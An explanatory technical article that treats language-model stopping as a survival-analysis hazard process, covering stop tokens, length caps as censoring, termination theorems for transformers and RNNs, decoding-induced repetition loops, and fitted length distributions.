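# Treating language model stopping decisions as a hazard process

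## How a language model stops, and the survival terms that describe it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the software around the model draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* calls this loop autoregressive generation. Nothing in the loop fixes the length of the answer beforehand. The model's vocabulary also contains one or more stop tokens, which carry no words, and the answer ends when the software draws one of them. So at every step, the model assigns some probability to ending the answer there.

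Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine's failure. The hazard is the chance that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If we treat stopping as the event and measure time in tokens, many existing methods from survival analysis apply to language models, along with some well-known problems.

### The ways an output can end

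*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a collection of next-symbol probabilities over an alphabet plus an end-of-sequence symbol (EOS). The probability of a finite text is then the product of its tokens' probabilities and the probability of EOS after the last token. Many papers omit the EOS factor to save space, which Cotterell and colleagues call an error.

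Deployed systems can stop an output for several reasons. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide to stopping in Hugging Face's widely used software library, describes tests that run after every drawn token. The output ends if the newest token is in the set of stop tokens, if the text contains a string that the caller named, or if the output has reached its maximum length or time limit. The set often contains several tokens, with three for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models and two for the Qwen 3 chat models. It is stored in a configuration file that isn't used in training, so the same weights can stop or run on depending on one line of settings. If that line is empty, the output continues to the length limit. If a developer adds a chat format but forgets to list its end-of-turn marker, the model can produce the marker and keep going. When a model never stops,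 it therefore makes sense to check this file before blaming the training.

Stop tokens also differ in meaning. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 4, only pretrained models without chat training produce an end-of-text token, while an end-of-turn token marks the point where the model "has determined that it has finished". For Llama 3.1, Meta also lists an end-of-message token, which marks points where the software may need to execute something.

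Models that reason before they answer have another special token, which ends the reasoning section but not the output. This token therefore has its own hazard, and a model could time one of the two stops well and the other badly.

An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. Each of its messages ends, and at some point the whole run ends. Some agent frameworks provide an explicit "finish" action to end the run, but the sample loop in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has none. When a message ends in a tool call, the loop runs the tool and calls the model again. It treats any other ending as the final response, even when the system has cut the message off at the token cap, so it can treat a truncated run as finished unless the developer adds the check that the same page recommends.

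| Ending | Where it comes from | Anthropic's label | What it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token | The model | end_turn | The response |
| Tool call | The model | tool_use | One message in a longer run |
| Token that closes the reasoning | The model, unless software inserts it | None | The reasoning section |
| "Finish" action | The model | None of its own | An agent's run |
| User-defined stop string | The caller | stop_sequence | The response |
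| Token cap | The caller | max_tokens | The response, finished or not |
| Full context window | The system | model_context_window_exceeded | The response, finished or not |
| Limit on rounds of server-side tools | The system | pause_turn | A turn that can resume |
| Safety classifier | The system | refusal | The response |

When a stop string ends a response, the model wrote the string, but the caller chose to make it an ending, and the model might well have continued. Some logs don't distinguish this from a natural stop. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists the same value, "stop", for both. The cap has its own value, "length", and tool calls and content filtering have theirs. Such logs are safe for studying the model's own stopping only if the caller set no stop strings.

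### Hazard, survival and expected length

Let L be the length of a response in tokens, counting the stop token as the last one. The hazard at step t is

h(t) = P(L = t | L ≥ t),

the chance of stopping at step t among responses that got that far. Because tokens come in whole steps, this is an ordinary probability between 0 and 1. In continuous time a hazard is a rate instead, as *Survival prediction models* explains, and can exceed 1.

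A response that is still running after t tokens has passed up every earlier chance to stop. The survival function, the share of responses still running after t tokens, is therefore a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), with S(0) = 1.

To have length exactly t, a response must reach step t and then stop there, which gives the length distribution:

P(L = t) = h(t) × S(t − 1).

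The expected length is a plain sum of survival values:

E[L] = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …

S(t − 1) is the chance that step t takes place, so adding these chances over all steps gives the expected length. The hazard, survival and length formulas are standard, and Piller, Orsini and colleagues (2026) set them out for time-to-event data in general in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026) apply them, including the sum for expected length, to the end-of-sequence token in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*. They work with models that fill in masked positions across a whole text instead of writing from left to right, and have to assume that the chances of ending at different positions are independent given the prompt.

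### A worked example, and what a cap does to it

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at every step. The mean length is then 1/0.01 = 100 tokens. The median is lower, about 69, because a few very long responses pull the mean up. The share of responses still running after 300 tokens is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With a hazard of 0.005, that share is about 22%. Lowering the hazard by only half a percentage point per token therefore more than quadruples the number of responses that hit a cap of 300 tokens.

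| | Hazard 0.01 | Hazard 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length without a cap | 100 | 200 |
| Median length without a cap | 69 | 139 |
| Still running after 300 tokens | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| Mean recorded length with a cap of 300 | 95 | 156 |
| Mean length of responses that stopped by the cap | 85 | 114 |

No real model behaves like this. Under a constant hazard, the most likely length is one token, because h(t) × S(t − 1) shrinks as t grows. The last two rows of the example still show how a length cap distorts comparisons. Without the cap, the second model's responses would be twice as long as the first's on average, but the recorded averages are 156 and 95, and dropping the capped responses gives 114 and 85.

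A response is censored if the cap cut it off before it ended by itself. Its natural length is unknown, except that it exceeds the logged length.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three answers Qwen3-8B gave when asked for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first reaches the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second makes a division error, rejects 97 and settles on 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third is still testing small primes when it is cut off at the 4,096-token cap. The paper counts every response recorded at exactly 4,096 tokens as censored, because the records don't show whether the model stopped naturally on the last permitted token or was cut off.

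Survival methods keep censored responses and use the fact that each one reached the cap without stopping. A response that stops at step t contributes h(t) × S(t − 1) to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. A response censored at a cap C contributes S(C), the probability of not having stopped by step C. If the hazard is constant, its maximum likelihood estimate is the number of stops divided by the number of steps at which a stop could have happened. For example, of 1,000 responses with a hazard of 0.005 and a cap of 300, about 778 stop, and all 1,000 together take about 155,500 steps, which gives an estimate of 0.005, the true hazard.

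This works because a fixed cap falls in the same place whatever the response says. Common methods for censored data, such as the Kaplan-Meier estimator, require the cutoff to be independent of when the event would have happened. A stop string breaks that condition because it is triggered by the text itself, often by text that comes near an ending. When independence fails, Piller and colleagues point to competing risks, the part of survival analysis that deals with several kinds of event when only one can happen first. Even with a fixed cap, a response may not have a natural length. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 25 of 31 capped responses from three models ended in exactly repeating text, and a loop like that might never have stopped.

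### The stopping probability is not the population hazard

The formulas so far describe a pool of responses, but at each step the model works from one exact text. The stopping probability is the total probability the model gives its stop tokens after that text. It changes with every word, and is normally close to zero in the middle of a sentence but may be close to one after the full stop of a complete answer. Details that look harmless can also change it. Anthropic warns developers that a line of text placed directly after a tool's result can lead its model Claude to end the turn at once, with two or three tokens and no content.

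Ordinary training already fits a hazard at this level. Write q(t) for the stopping probability at step t. The probability of any ordinary token is (1 − q(t)), the chance of not stopping, times the chance of that token given no stop. Cotterell and colleagues' product for a whole text then splits into two parts. One part concerns which words come. The other is

(1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(L − 1)) × q(L),

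which has exactly the form that Piller and colleagues give for a case whose event the observer saw. Training that makes human-written texts more probable is, among other things, a survival regression in which the whole preceding text serves as the predictor. A training text that someone chopped before its end supplies only the (1 − q) factors, as a censored case would.

The population hazard at a given length is the share of responses still running at that length that stop there. If the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, the population hazard at step t is the average of each response's stopping probability, q(t), over the responses still running. The mix of responses still running changes as t grows, because those with high stopping probabilities stop early.

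A group's hazard can fall even when no individual's risk changes. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a trial in which half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk. In the control group, carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at a constant 0.1. The hazard of the whole group starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 because the carriers die sooner, and by time 5 they make up only 21 of the 173 survivors. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that one should read a hazard as the event rate among survivors, and in general not as a risk that each individual shares. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* gives the general version. If each case has a hidden multiplier on its hazard, the average multiplier among those still at risk generally falls over time.

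The two constant hazards from the worked example behave the same way when mixed half and half, as if one kind of question drew short answers and another drew long ones. The population hazard falls from 0.0075 at the first token to about 0.0059 after 300 tokens. Someone who sees only this curve could conclude that the model becomes less likely to stop as a response gets longer, even though the hazard is constant within each response.

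Averaging can also hide good behaviour. Suppose one model stops with probability one at the proper end of each text and zero everywhere else, and the proper answers to its questions vary in length so that 1% of those still running end at each step. A second model stops with probability 0.01 after every token, regardless of what it has just written, and breaks off mid-sentence most of the time. Both models have a population hazard of 0.01 at every step, so their length distributions are identical and no analysis of pooled lengths can tell them apart.

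Software often alters the model's probabilities before drawing a token, for instance by discarding unlikely candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a stop token with probability 0.3 is certain to be chosen if every other token is less likely, and is never chosen if another is more likely. The probabilities are also harder to obtain than the lengths. OpenAI's interface reports a token's log probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely at its position, and otherwise returns a placeholder of −9999, so a small chance of stopping may not be reported.

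### What the evidence has to answer

In one sense, stopping can always be modelled as a hazard process, because a language model that writes from left to right gives a stopping probability at every step. It is harder to establish whether a much simpler model, such as a curve over length with a few facts about the question, describes recorded lengths and predicts new ones.

A model's stopping probabilities are calibrated if they match how often texts actually end: of all the places where the model gives a stopping probability of 0.2, about one in five should be an ending. Calibration has to be measured against a specified set of texts, because a model's own outputs and human-written texts may end in different places. A model is automatically calibrated against its own unaltered samples, because the software draws each stop from the probability being tested. The informative comparison is with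 reference endings, the places where human-written or otherwise accepted texts end. A model whose later training rewarded something other than matching such texts could drift away from them, and the direction of the drift may be a clue to what the training rewarded.

An audit should catch two kinds of bad stop. A premature stop leaves out content or work that the task required, and a runaway generation continues past any useful end until it reaches the length cap. Length alone doesn't identify either failure, because some questions need four words and others four thousand. An alarm based on hazards therefore has to distinguish failures from good responses of similar length, and it has to flag runaways early enough to save tokens compared with waiting for the cap.

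## What theory says about whether generation ends

In a deployed system, the token cap ensures that every response ends. Without a cap, whether a response ends depends on the stopping probabilities, and even a model that could stop at any step may sometimes run forever. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this happens. They call a model tight if its output ends with probability 1. If a model isn't tight, some probability goes to infinite sequences, so the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than 1.

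Their simplest example has a two-letter alphabet. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write more b's. An output therefore ends only if it stops before the first b, which has probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third. The population hazard is 0.1 at the first chance to stop and about 0.004 ten steps later, because a growing share of the outputs still running can no longer stop.

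Text generation ends with probability 1 if the model was built by counting letter sequences in a finite corpus. Every letter in the corpus belongs to a text that ended, so the model can reach an ending from any point it can get to. Neural networks don't get their probabilities from counts, so they need a different argument.

A language model is a probability distribution over finite texts only if the stop token appears after finitely many steps with probability 1, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. This property is called tightness. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for verifying language models, needs the same assumption for its probability bounds. A maximum length satisfies it trivially.

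### When the hazards add up to infinity

Let h(t) be the population hazard at step t. Du and colleagues' theorem is that generation ends with probability 1 if and only if

h(t) = 1 for some t, or h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … = ∞.

The survival function shows why. S(n) is the product of the factors 1 − h(t) up to step n, and 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), so

S(n) ≤ exp(−(h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n))).

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and so does the share of outputs still running. Du and colleagues prove this half as a lemma about events of any kind. Each event has some probability of happening given that none of the earlier ones did, and if these probabilities add up to infinity, the probability that no event ever happens is zero.

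For the other half, suppose that the sum is finite and that no hazard equals 1. Beyond some step, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, so an output that gets that far has a chance of less than one half of ever stopping. Some outputs do get that far, because no earlier hazard was 1, so a positive share of outputs never ends. The theorem needs its first clause to cover models with a fixed maximum length. If a model always stops at the tenth token, its hazards add up to only 1, but every output ends.

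The condition is exact but hard to check, because the population hazard averages the stopping probability over every possible text of a given length, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with length. Du and colleagues mostly use a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Generation ends with probability 1 if the stopping probability is at least f(t) after every text of t − 1 tokens and the sum f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. The bound f(t) may be zero at some steps, so a model that stops with probability 0.1 at even steps and never at odd ones still passes.

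### Two small networks, one that leaks and one that doesn't

A recurrent neural network reads a text one token at a time and carries a state forward from each token to the next. Du and colleagues construct two such networks whose alphabet has a single letter, a. Only one text of each length is possible, so the stopping probability at each length equals the population hazard.

In the first network the state grows by 1 at each step, and the stopping probability is 1/(e^t + 1). It starts at 0.5 for t = 0, then falls to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. It never reaches zero, but all the hazards together add up to only about 0.96. The share of outputs that never end is

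0.5 × 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.953 × … ≈ 0.298,

or about 30%. An output that is still running after t = 10 has less than one chance in 30,000 of ever stopping. The 30% depends on starting the count at t = 0, where the hazard is one half. If the count started at t = 1, about 60% of outputs would never end.

In the second network the state grows only as the logarithm of t, and the stopping probability is 1/(t + 1), with t starting at 1. This also falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. Every output ends. In the survival function, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

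S(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

Half of the outputs stop at the first step, one in 1,000 is still running after 999 tokens, and one in a million is still running after 999,999. The expected length is the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The mean recorded length would be about 7.5 with a cap of 1,000 tokens and about 14.4 with a cap of a million, and it would keep rising slowly as the cap increased. An output that has already run for n tokens has an even chance of running for at least another n + 1.

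So a proof that generation ends with probability 1 doesn't mean the lengths are usable. Whether real response lengths have tails this heavy is an empirical question.

### Why transformers always end, and how little that guarantees

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. In their proof, each token enters the network as the sum of a word vector and a position vector. The vocabulary is finite and the entries of the position vectors lie between −1 and 1, so all inputs lie in one bounded region, however long the text is. The attention step replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them. The other parts of a layer apply fixed continuous functions to one vector at a time, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region onto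 another such region. After a fixed number of layers, the final vectors therefore still lie in a bounded region that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The stopping probability is a continuous function of the final vector. Transformers normally compute it with the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and never returns zero. The stopping probability therefore has a minimum ε > 0 over the region. The hazard is at least ε at every step, so S(n) is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

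A recurrent network lacks this protection unless it squashes its state into a fixed range. Its computation gets deeper with every token, so its state can otherwise grow without limit, as in the first example. The transformer proof doesn't cover models that replace softmax with a function that can return exactly zero.

ε may be too small to guarantee a reasonable length. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, a paper about human reading, shows that if every token, including the stop token, always has a probability of at least η, the mean length is at most (1 − η)/η. The probabilities must add up to 1, so η can't exceed one divided by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lowest bound this argument could give is a mean of 99,999 tokens. The real minimum probability is likely to be far below 1 in 100,000, since a good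 model gives the stop token almost no probability in the middle of a word. If ε were one in a billion, that floor alone would guarantee an ending within 100,000 tokens for only about one output in 10,000.

A floor on the stopping probability high enough to be useful would cut off many answers early. To guarantee that 99% of outputs end within 4,096 tokens, the stopping probability would have to be at least 0.0011 at every token, including in the middle of words. That floor would cut off about 43% of the answers that need 500 tokens. A transformer that reliably stops within a practical cap does so because its stopping probability rises at suitable places, which the theorem does not explain.

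### Decoding rules that remove the stop token

The argument so far assumes that the software draws tokens directly from the model's probabilities, but software often modifies those probabilities first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

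If the sampling rule removes the stop token, the hazard at that step is zero, whatever probability the model gave the token. If the rule keeps it, the hazard rises because the token's probability is divided by the total probability of the kept tokens. A stopping probability of 0.3 becomes 0.5 when that total is 0.6. The rule can therefore make stopping less likely at some steps of a response and more likely at others.

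In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) construct a recurrent network with a bounded state, so under plain sampling every output ends. They choose its weights so that the stop token is always the least likely token. Any rule that discards even just the least likely token at each step then produces an infinite output with probability 1.

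That network is contrived, but Du and colleagues have a more ordinary case. If their two-letter model is changed so that after a *b* it writes another *b* with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, the stopping probability is 0.1 after either letter, and plain sampling takes ten steps on average to stop. Greedy decoding writes *a* forever, because the most likely token after each *a* is another *a*, with probability 0.7.

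To see whether trained models do the same, Welleck and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia. They gave the networks the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. Under plain sampling, none did. Under greedy decoding, 12.35% did with a simple recurrent network and about 1.5% with an LSTM, a recurrent design with a better memory. Keeping two candidates per step instead of one reduced both rates to 0.01%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. Many of the continuations that didn't end repeated the same words. Given the start of a sentence about the poet Du Fu, one of the recurrent models continued with "a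 member of the Order of the Order of the Order" and kept repeating the phrase.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) works out when a repetition loop becomes inescapable under current sampling rules. Temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, can't lock a loop by itself because every token keeps some chance, but truncation can, because it removes the less likely tokens. Under top-p, the next token of the loop becomes the only candidate once its probability reaches the threshold. Min-p keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one, so a loop position locks when the runner-up falls below that fraction. The stop token can't be sampled at a locked position, so if every position in the loop stays locked, only the length cap can end the output.

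The order in which a sampler applies temperature and truncation also affects whether generation can get stuck in a loop. llama.cpp truncates first by default, while Hugging Face's library applies temperature first. When a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes every alternative to a loop token whose original probability is only 0.75. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 normally removes every alternative only if the loop token is more than 20 times as likely as the runner-up, but about 4.5 times is enough when a temperature of 0.5 is applied first. Lowering the temperature to get more careful answers may therefore make endless loops more likely.

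Welleck and colleagues' first remedy, consistent sampling, adds the stop token to the set of candidate tokens at every step. After rescaling, the token's probability is never lower than it was in the model's original distribution, so generation still ends with probability 1 if the model's stopping probability has a positive floor. In their tests this removed most of the few remaining runaways, though with the simple network and a nucleus threshold of 0.2 the rate only fell from 0.06% to 0.04%. They attribute the rest to the finite length limit. The remedy doesn't change the relative odds of the other tokens, so a loop can continue until the software draws the stop token, which may take a very long time if that token's probability is tiny.

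### Building the stop into the model

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so a small stopping probability never wins. For this case Welleck and colleagues changed the model itself. In their self-terminating model the stopping probability is

q(t) = 1 − c(1) × c(2) × … × c(t),

where the network computes each factor c and no factor can exceed 1 − ε. Here ε is a constant that the developer sets. Every step multiplies in another factor below 1, so q(t) can only rise, and it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Once it passes one half, the stop token is the most likely token and greedy decoding has to choose it.

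The floor passes one half at about step 0.69/ε, which explains the pattern in the results. With ε = 0.001 that is step 693, well within the limit of 1,500, and neither recurrent network produced a runaway. With ε = 0.0001 it is step 6,931, past the limit, and a few runaways remained. The GPT-2 experiment used ε = 0.0025, which forces a stop by step 277. The share of continuations reaching 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero, but this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, from 20.92 to 27.25.

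*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) traces the drawback to the rule that q(t) can only rise. Suppose the training data contain two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." Half of the texts end after "boy", so the best stopping probability there is 1/2. It should be zero before that point, and if the text continues with a comma, it should return to zero until the second sentence is complete. A self-terminating model can't lower it again, so if it gives 1/2 after "boy", it must give more than 1/2 at each later step. The rest of the second text is seven tokens long, counting punctuation, so its probability after "boy" would be below 1/128 when it should be 1/2. Training will push towards a compromise, with a stopping probability that is too low after "boy" and too high afterwards.

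Hazards therefore have to be able to fall. Choi and colleagues keep the rising floor but let the stopping probability move freely above it. Their formula rearranges to

1 − q(t) = (1 − λ(t)) × (1 − ε)^t,

where λ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. The chance of continuing is the network's own judgement times a factor that slowly shrinks. The floor still tends to 1, so they can prove that generation ends under greedy decoding, top-k, nucleus sampling and beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once.

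In experiments with GPT-2 and ε = 0.00001, perplexity was 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the plain model. But with that ε the floor doesn't reach one half until about step 69,300, and the experiments stopped at 1,000 tokens, so they barely tested the guarantee. Under greedy decoding, 23% of continuations ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the plain model. The standard deviations across ten training runs were 10 and 8 percentage points, so this difference is well within the variation between runs. Raising ε to 0.0005 lowered the rate to 7% but increased perplexity to 21.63.

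| Model and study | Decoding | Limit in tokens | Plain | Self-terminating | Non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, Welleck and colleagues | Greedy | 1,500 | 12.35% | 0% | Not tested |
| LSTM, Welleck and colleagues | Greedy | 1,500 | About 1.5% | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues | Greedy | 500 | 37.91% | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-2, Choi and colleagues | Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 1,000 | 25% | 73% | 21% |
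| GPT-2, Choi and colleagues | Top-2 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 73% looks odd for a model whose outputs provably end. Choi and colleagues again suspect that the rising hazard is the cause. With a small ε, the self-terminating model avoids early stops by keeping its stopping probability low, so its outputs are finite but needlessly long. As the last row shows, keeping one extra candidate solved the problem in these tests without any change to the model.

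With ε = 0.00001, the floor is too low to matter for greedy decoding within the limit, but it limits output length under plain sampling, where small hazards add up. The probability of continuing past n steps is at most the product of the factors (1 − ε)^t, which is (1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2). At most half of the outputs could therefore get past 372 tokens, and at most 0.7% past 1,000. That may suit Wikipedia paragraphs, but it would rule out tasks that need answers of several thousand tokens.

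These rates are for small models from 2020 and 2022. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), which used top-k sampling, fine-tuned models hit the length limit in 0.00% of cases in almost all settings, and the rate for base models was at most 0.0432. Some of the difference comes from the decoding rule, since GPT-2 also had no runaway generations under top-k. The problem persists in reasoning models, which still fall into loops.

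### An ending in the wrong place

A model can meet every condition above and still stop in absurd places. The earlier example model, which stops with probability 0.01 after every token, even in mid-sentence, is tight. A model that always stopped at the first token would also count as a success. In one of Choi and colleagues' sample outputs, the non-monotonic model states twice, in almost the same words, that a pop single was certified gold and then stops, which is a good result as measured by the non-termination rate.

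A model could be quite bad at stopping with little effect on its perplexity, the usual measure of its quality. Perplexity includes the model's prediction of the stop token, but each text has only one. Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.01 at the true end of a 100-token passage, and a better model gives it 0.5. If the models are otherwise identical, the better model's perplexity on that passage is only about 4% lower.

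Choi and colleagues also plotted the stopping probability along Wikipedia passages that the models hadn't seen. For the plain and non-monotonic versions of GPT-2, the probability rose where a text could plausibly end, such as after a full stop. Most full stops don't end a text, though, so how high it rises matters as much as where. No theorem about termination determines how high it should rise, and one can judge that only by counting how often texts end at such points.

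## Survival models fitted to recorded response lengths

Choi and colleagues plotted the stopping probability along a text, which requires access to the model's output at every token. Most people who run language models only have logs of each response's length and whether the cap cut it off. These logs are enough to estimate the population hazard and the survival function, but they don't contain the stopping probabilities of individual responses.

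### Estimating lengths when caps cut some responses off

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate a survival function from data with censored cases. At each length where at least one response stopped, let d be the number that stopped there and n the number still running just before. The estimated hazard is d/n, and the estimated survival function multiplies the chances of not stopping:

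S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all such lengths up to t.

A capped response counts towards n until the cap cuts it off, and it never counts towards d.

Suppose three responses stop by themselves after 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and length caps cut off two others after 150 and 400. The estimated share still running after 200 tokens is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The second denominator is 3 because only three responses were still running just before token 200. Counting the capped responses as complete would give 2/5, or 40%, and dropping them would give 1/3, or 33%.

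Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the estimator on recorded chatbot conversations whose full lengths were known. He treated the last reply as the response and everything before it as the prompt, and limited the two together to a 512-token window. He then estimated the share of responses under 256 tokens in three ways.

| Method | Training data | Test data |
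|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| Counting capped responses as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Dropping capped responses | 0.601 | 0.653 |

Kaplan-Meier is clearly the best of the three, but its advantage depends on the caps differing between responses. A response's cap here is 512 minus the length of its prompt, so a prompt of 400 tokens leaves room for only 112. Counting a response cut off at that point as complete puts it under 256 tokens, when it might have run longer without the cap. If every response had a cap of 512, counting the responses under 256 tokens would give the right answer without any correction. Kaplan-Meier would give the same number, because the factors in its product cancel and leave the share of responses still running.

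The caps in this test may also break the estimator's main assumption, that the cutoff is independent of when the response would have ended. Long prompts have low caps, so their responses drop out early, and the later hazard estimates come mostly from short prompts. The estimator will therefore underestimate response lengths overall if long prompts tend to draw long answers, and overestimate them if long prompts tend to draw short answers. Nagpal's estimates tend to be slightly too long, though this could be chance.

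Evidence from real traffic doesn't settle whether longer prompts get longer responses. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a weak positive correlation between prompt length and response length on Alibaba's cloud service. *FineServe* (2026), a study of several deployed services, found that the median response length rises with prompt length at first, then falls for very long prompts, perhaps because many of those ask for summaries. Since the prompt determines the cap, one can account for either pattern by estimating the survival curve separately for prompts of similar length, or by including prompt length as a predictor in a regression.

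No method can recover what happens beyond a cap that all responses share. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.005 and a cap of 300 tokens, 22% of responses are still running at the cap. If all of these would have stopped at the next token, the mean length is about 156 tokens. If they would all have run to 100,000 tokens, the mean is above 22,000. The logs are identical in both cases. The median can still be estimated because more than half of the responses stopped before the cap.

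A few capped responses can greatly affect statistics on response length. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, six capped responses made up 0.04% of all responses but 4% of the output tokens and 60% of the sum of squared lengths. Any estimate of the variance of such lengths depends mainly on where the operator set the cap.

### How heavy the tails are

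With a constant hazard, lengths follow an exponential distribution, apart from rounding to whole tokens. A distribution has a heavy tail if very long responses are more common than any exponential curve allows. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tails by using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Repeating each prompt separates variation within a prompt from differences between prompts. The right-hand column below gives the values for a constant hazard.

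| | Average over prompts | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 90th percentile divided by median | 4.62 | 3.32 |
| 99th percentile divided by median | 10.77 | 6.64 |
| Share of tokens in the longest 10% of responses | 35.7% | 33.0% |

The tails are heavier than exponential, though not dramatically so on the first and last measures. Response lengths varied most for open-ended prompts. For conversation and role-play, the 90th percentile averaged 7.5 times the median, compared with 3 times for code and other structured output.

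Zheng and colleagues then fitted several curves to each prompt's 100 lengths and checked each fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. A curve passes if a gap that large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time.

| Curve | Prompts where it passed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-t | 93.1% | 3 |
| Log-t with fixed tail weight | 90.6% | 2 |
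| Log-normal | 60.3% | 2 |
| Gamma | 32.0% | 2 |
| Weibull | 19.0% | 2 |
| Exponential | 10.7% | 1 |

Lengths follow a log-normal curve if their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The log-t curve uses Student's t-distribution instead, which has heavier tails. The gamma and Weibull curves did poorly, and their hazards can only rise throughout, fall throughout or, in the exponential special case, stay constant. The log-normal curve also has two parameters, but its hazard rises and then falls, and it passed for far more prompts. For most prompts, then, responses are unlikely to stop at the very beginning, more likely to stop around the usual length, and less likely to do so after that.

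The pass rates overstate how well the log-t curve fits. With 100 responses, the test rejects a curve only if the gap between it and the data exceeds about 13 percentage points. That threshold is meant for curves chosen before seeing the data, but these curves were fitted to the same lengths used to test them, which narrows the gap. For a fitted log-normal curve, the correct threshold would be about 9 points. If the log-t curve were right for every prompt, a test this lenient should reject it for far fewer than 5% of prompts, but it did so for 6.9%. The test is also weakest in the tail, since only about one response in 100 lies beyond the 99th percentile. The ranking of the curves is more trustworthy than the pass rates because every curve had the same advantage and the two-parameter log-t still beat the other two-parameter curves by a wide margin.

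Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, found much less variation. They generated 16 responses per prompt with small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, coding, long documents and chat. A response's length typically differed from the median for its prompt by only 11.5% to 18.2% of that median, depending on the setting. A constant hazard would make this figure about 100%. For six example prompts with 100 responses each, the longest response was 2 to 4 times the median. They call this "consistent with" heavy tails, but a constant hazard would typically produce a ratio of about 7.

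The two papers are hard to reconcile fully, since both used Llama 3 and prompts from the same chatbot collection. One difference is the fixed system prompt, a standing instruction that Wang and colleagues placed before the user's text. In their test on 500 coding prompts, adding a system prompt typically shortened the responses and often made their lengths less variable. Heavy tails therefore seem to depend on the prompt and the instructions around it, so one shouldn't assume them for every use of a model.

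### When a falling hazard comes from a mixture

The earlier mix of two constant hazards illustrated that the population hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become less likely to stop as an individual response gets longer. The effect is much stronger when the hazards are further apart, such as when half of the responses have a constant hazard of 0.02 and the other half 0.002.

| Tokens so far | Share of running responses with hazard 0.02 | Population hazard at the next token |
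|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0110 |
| 50 | 29% | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.0045 |
| 200 | 2.6% | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.0020 |

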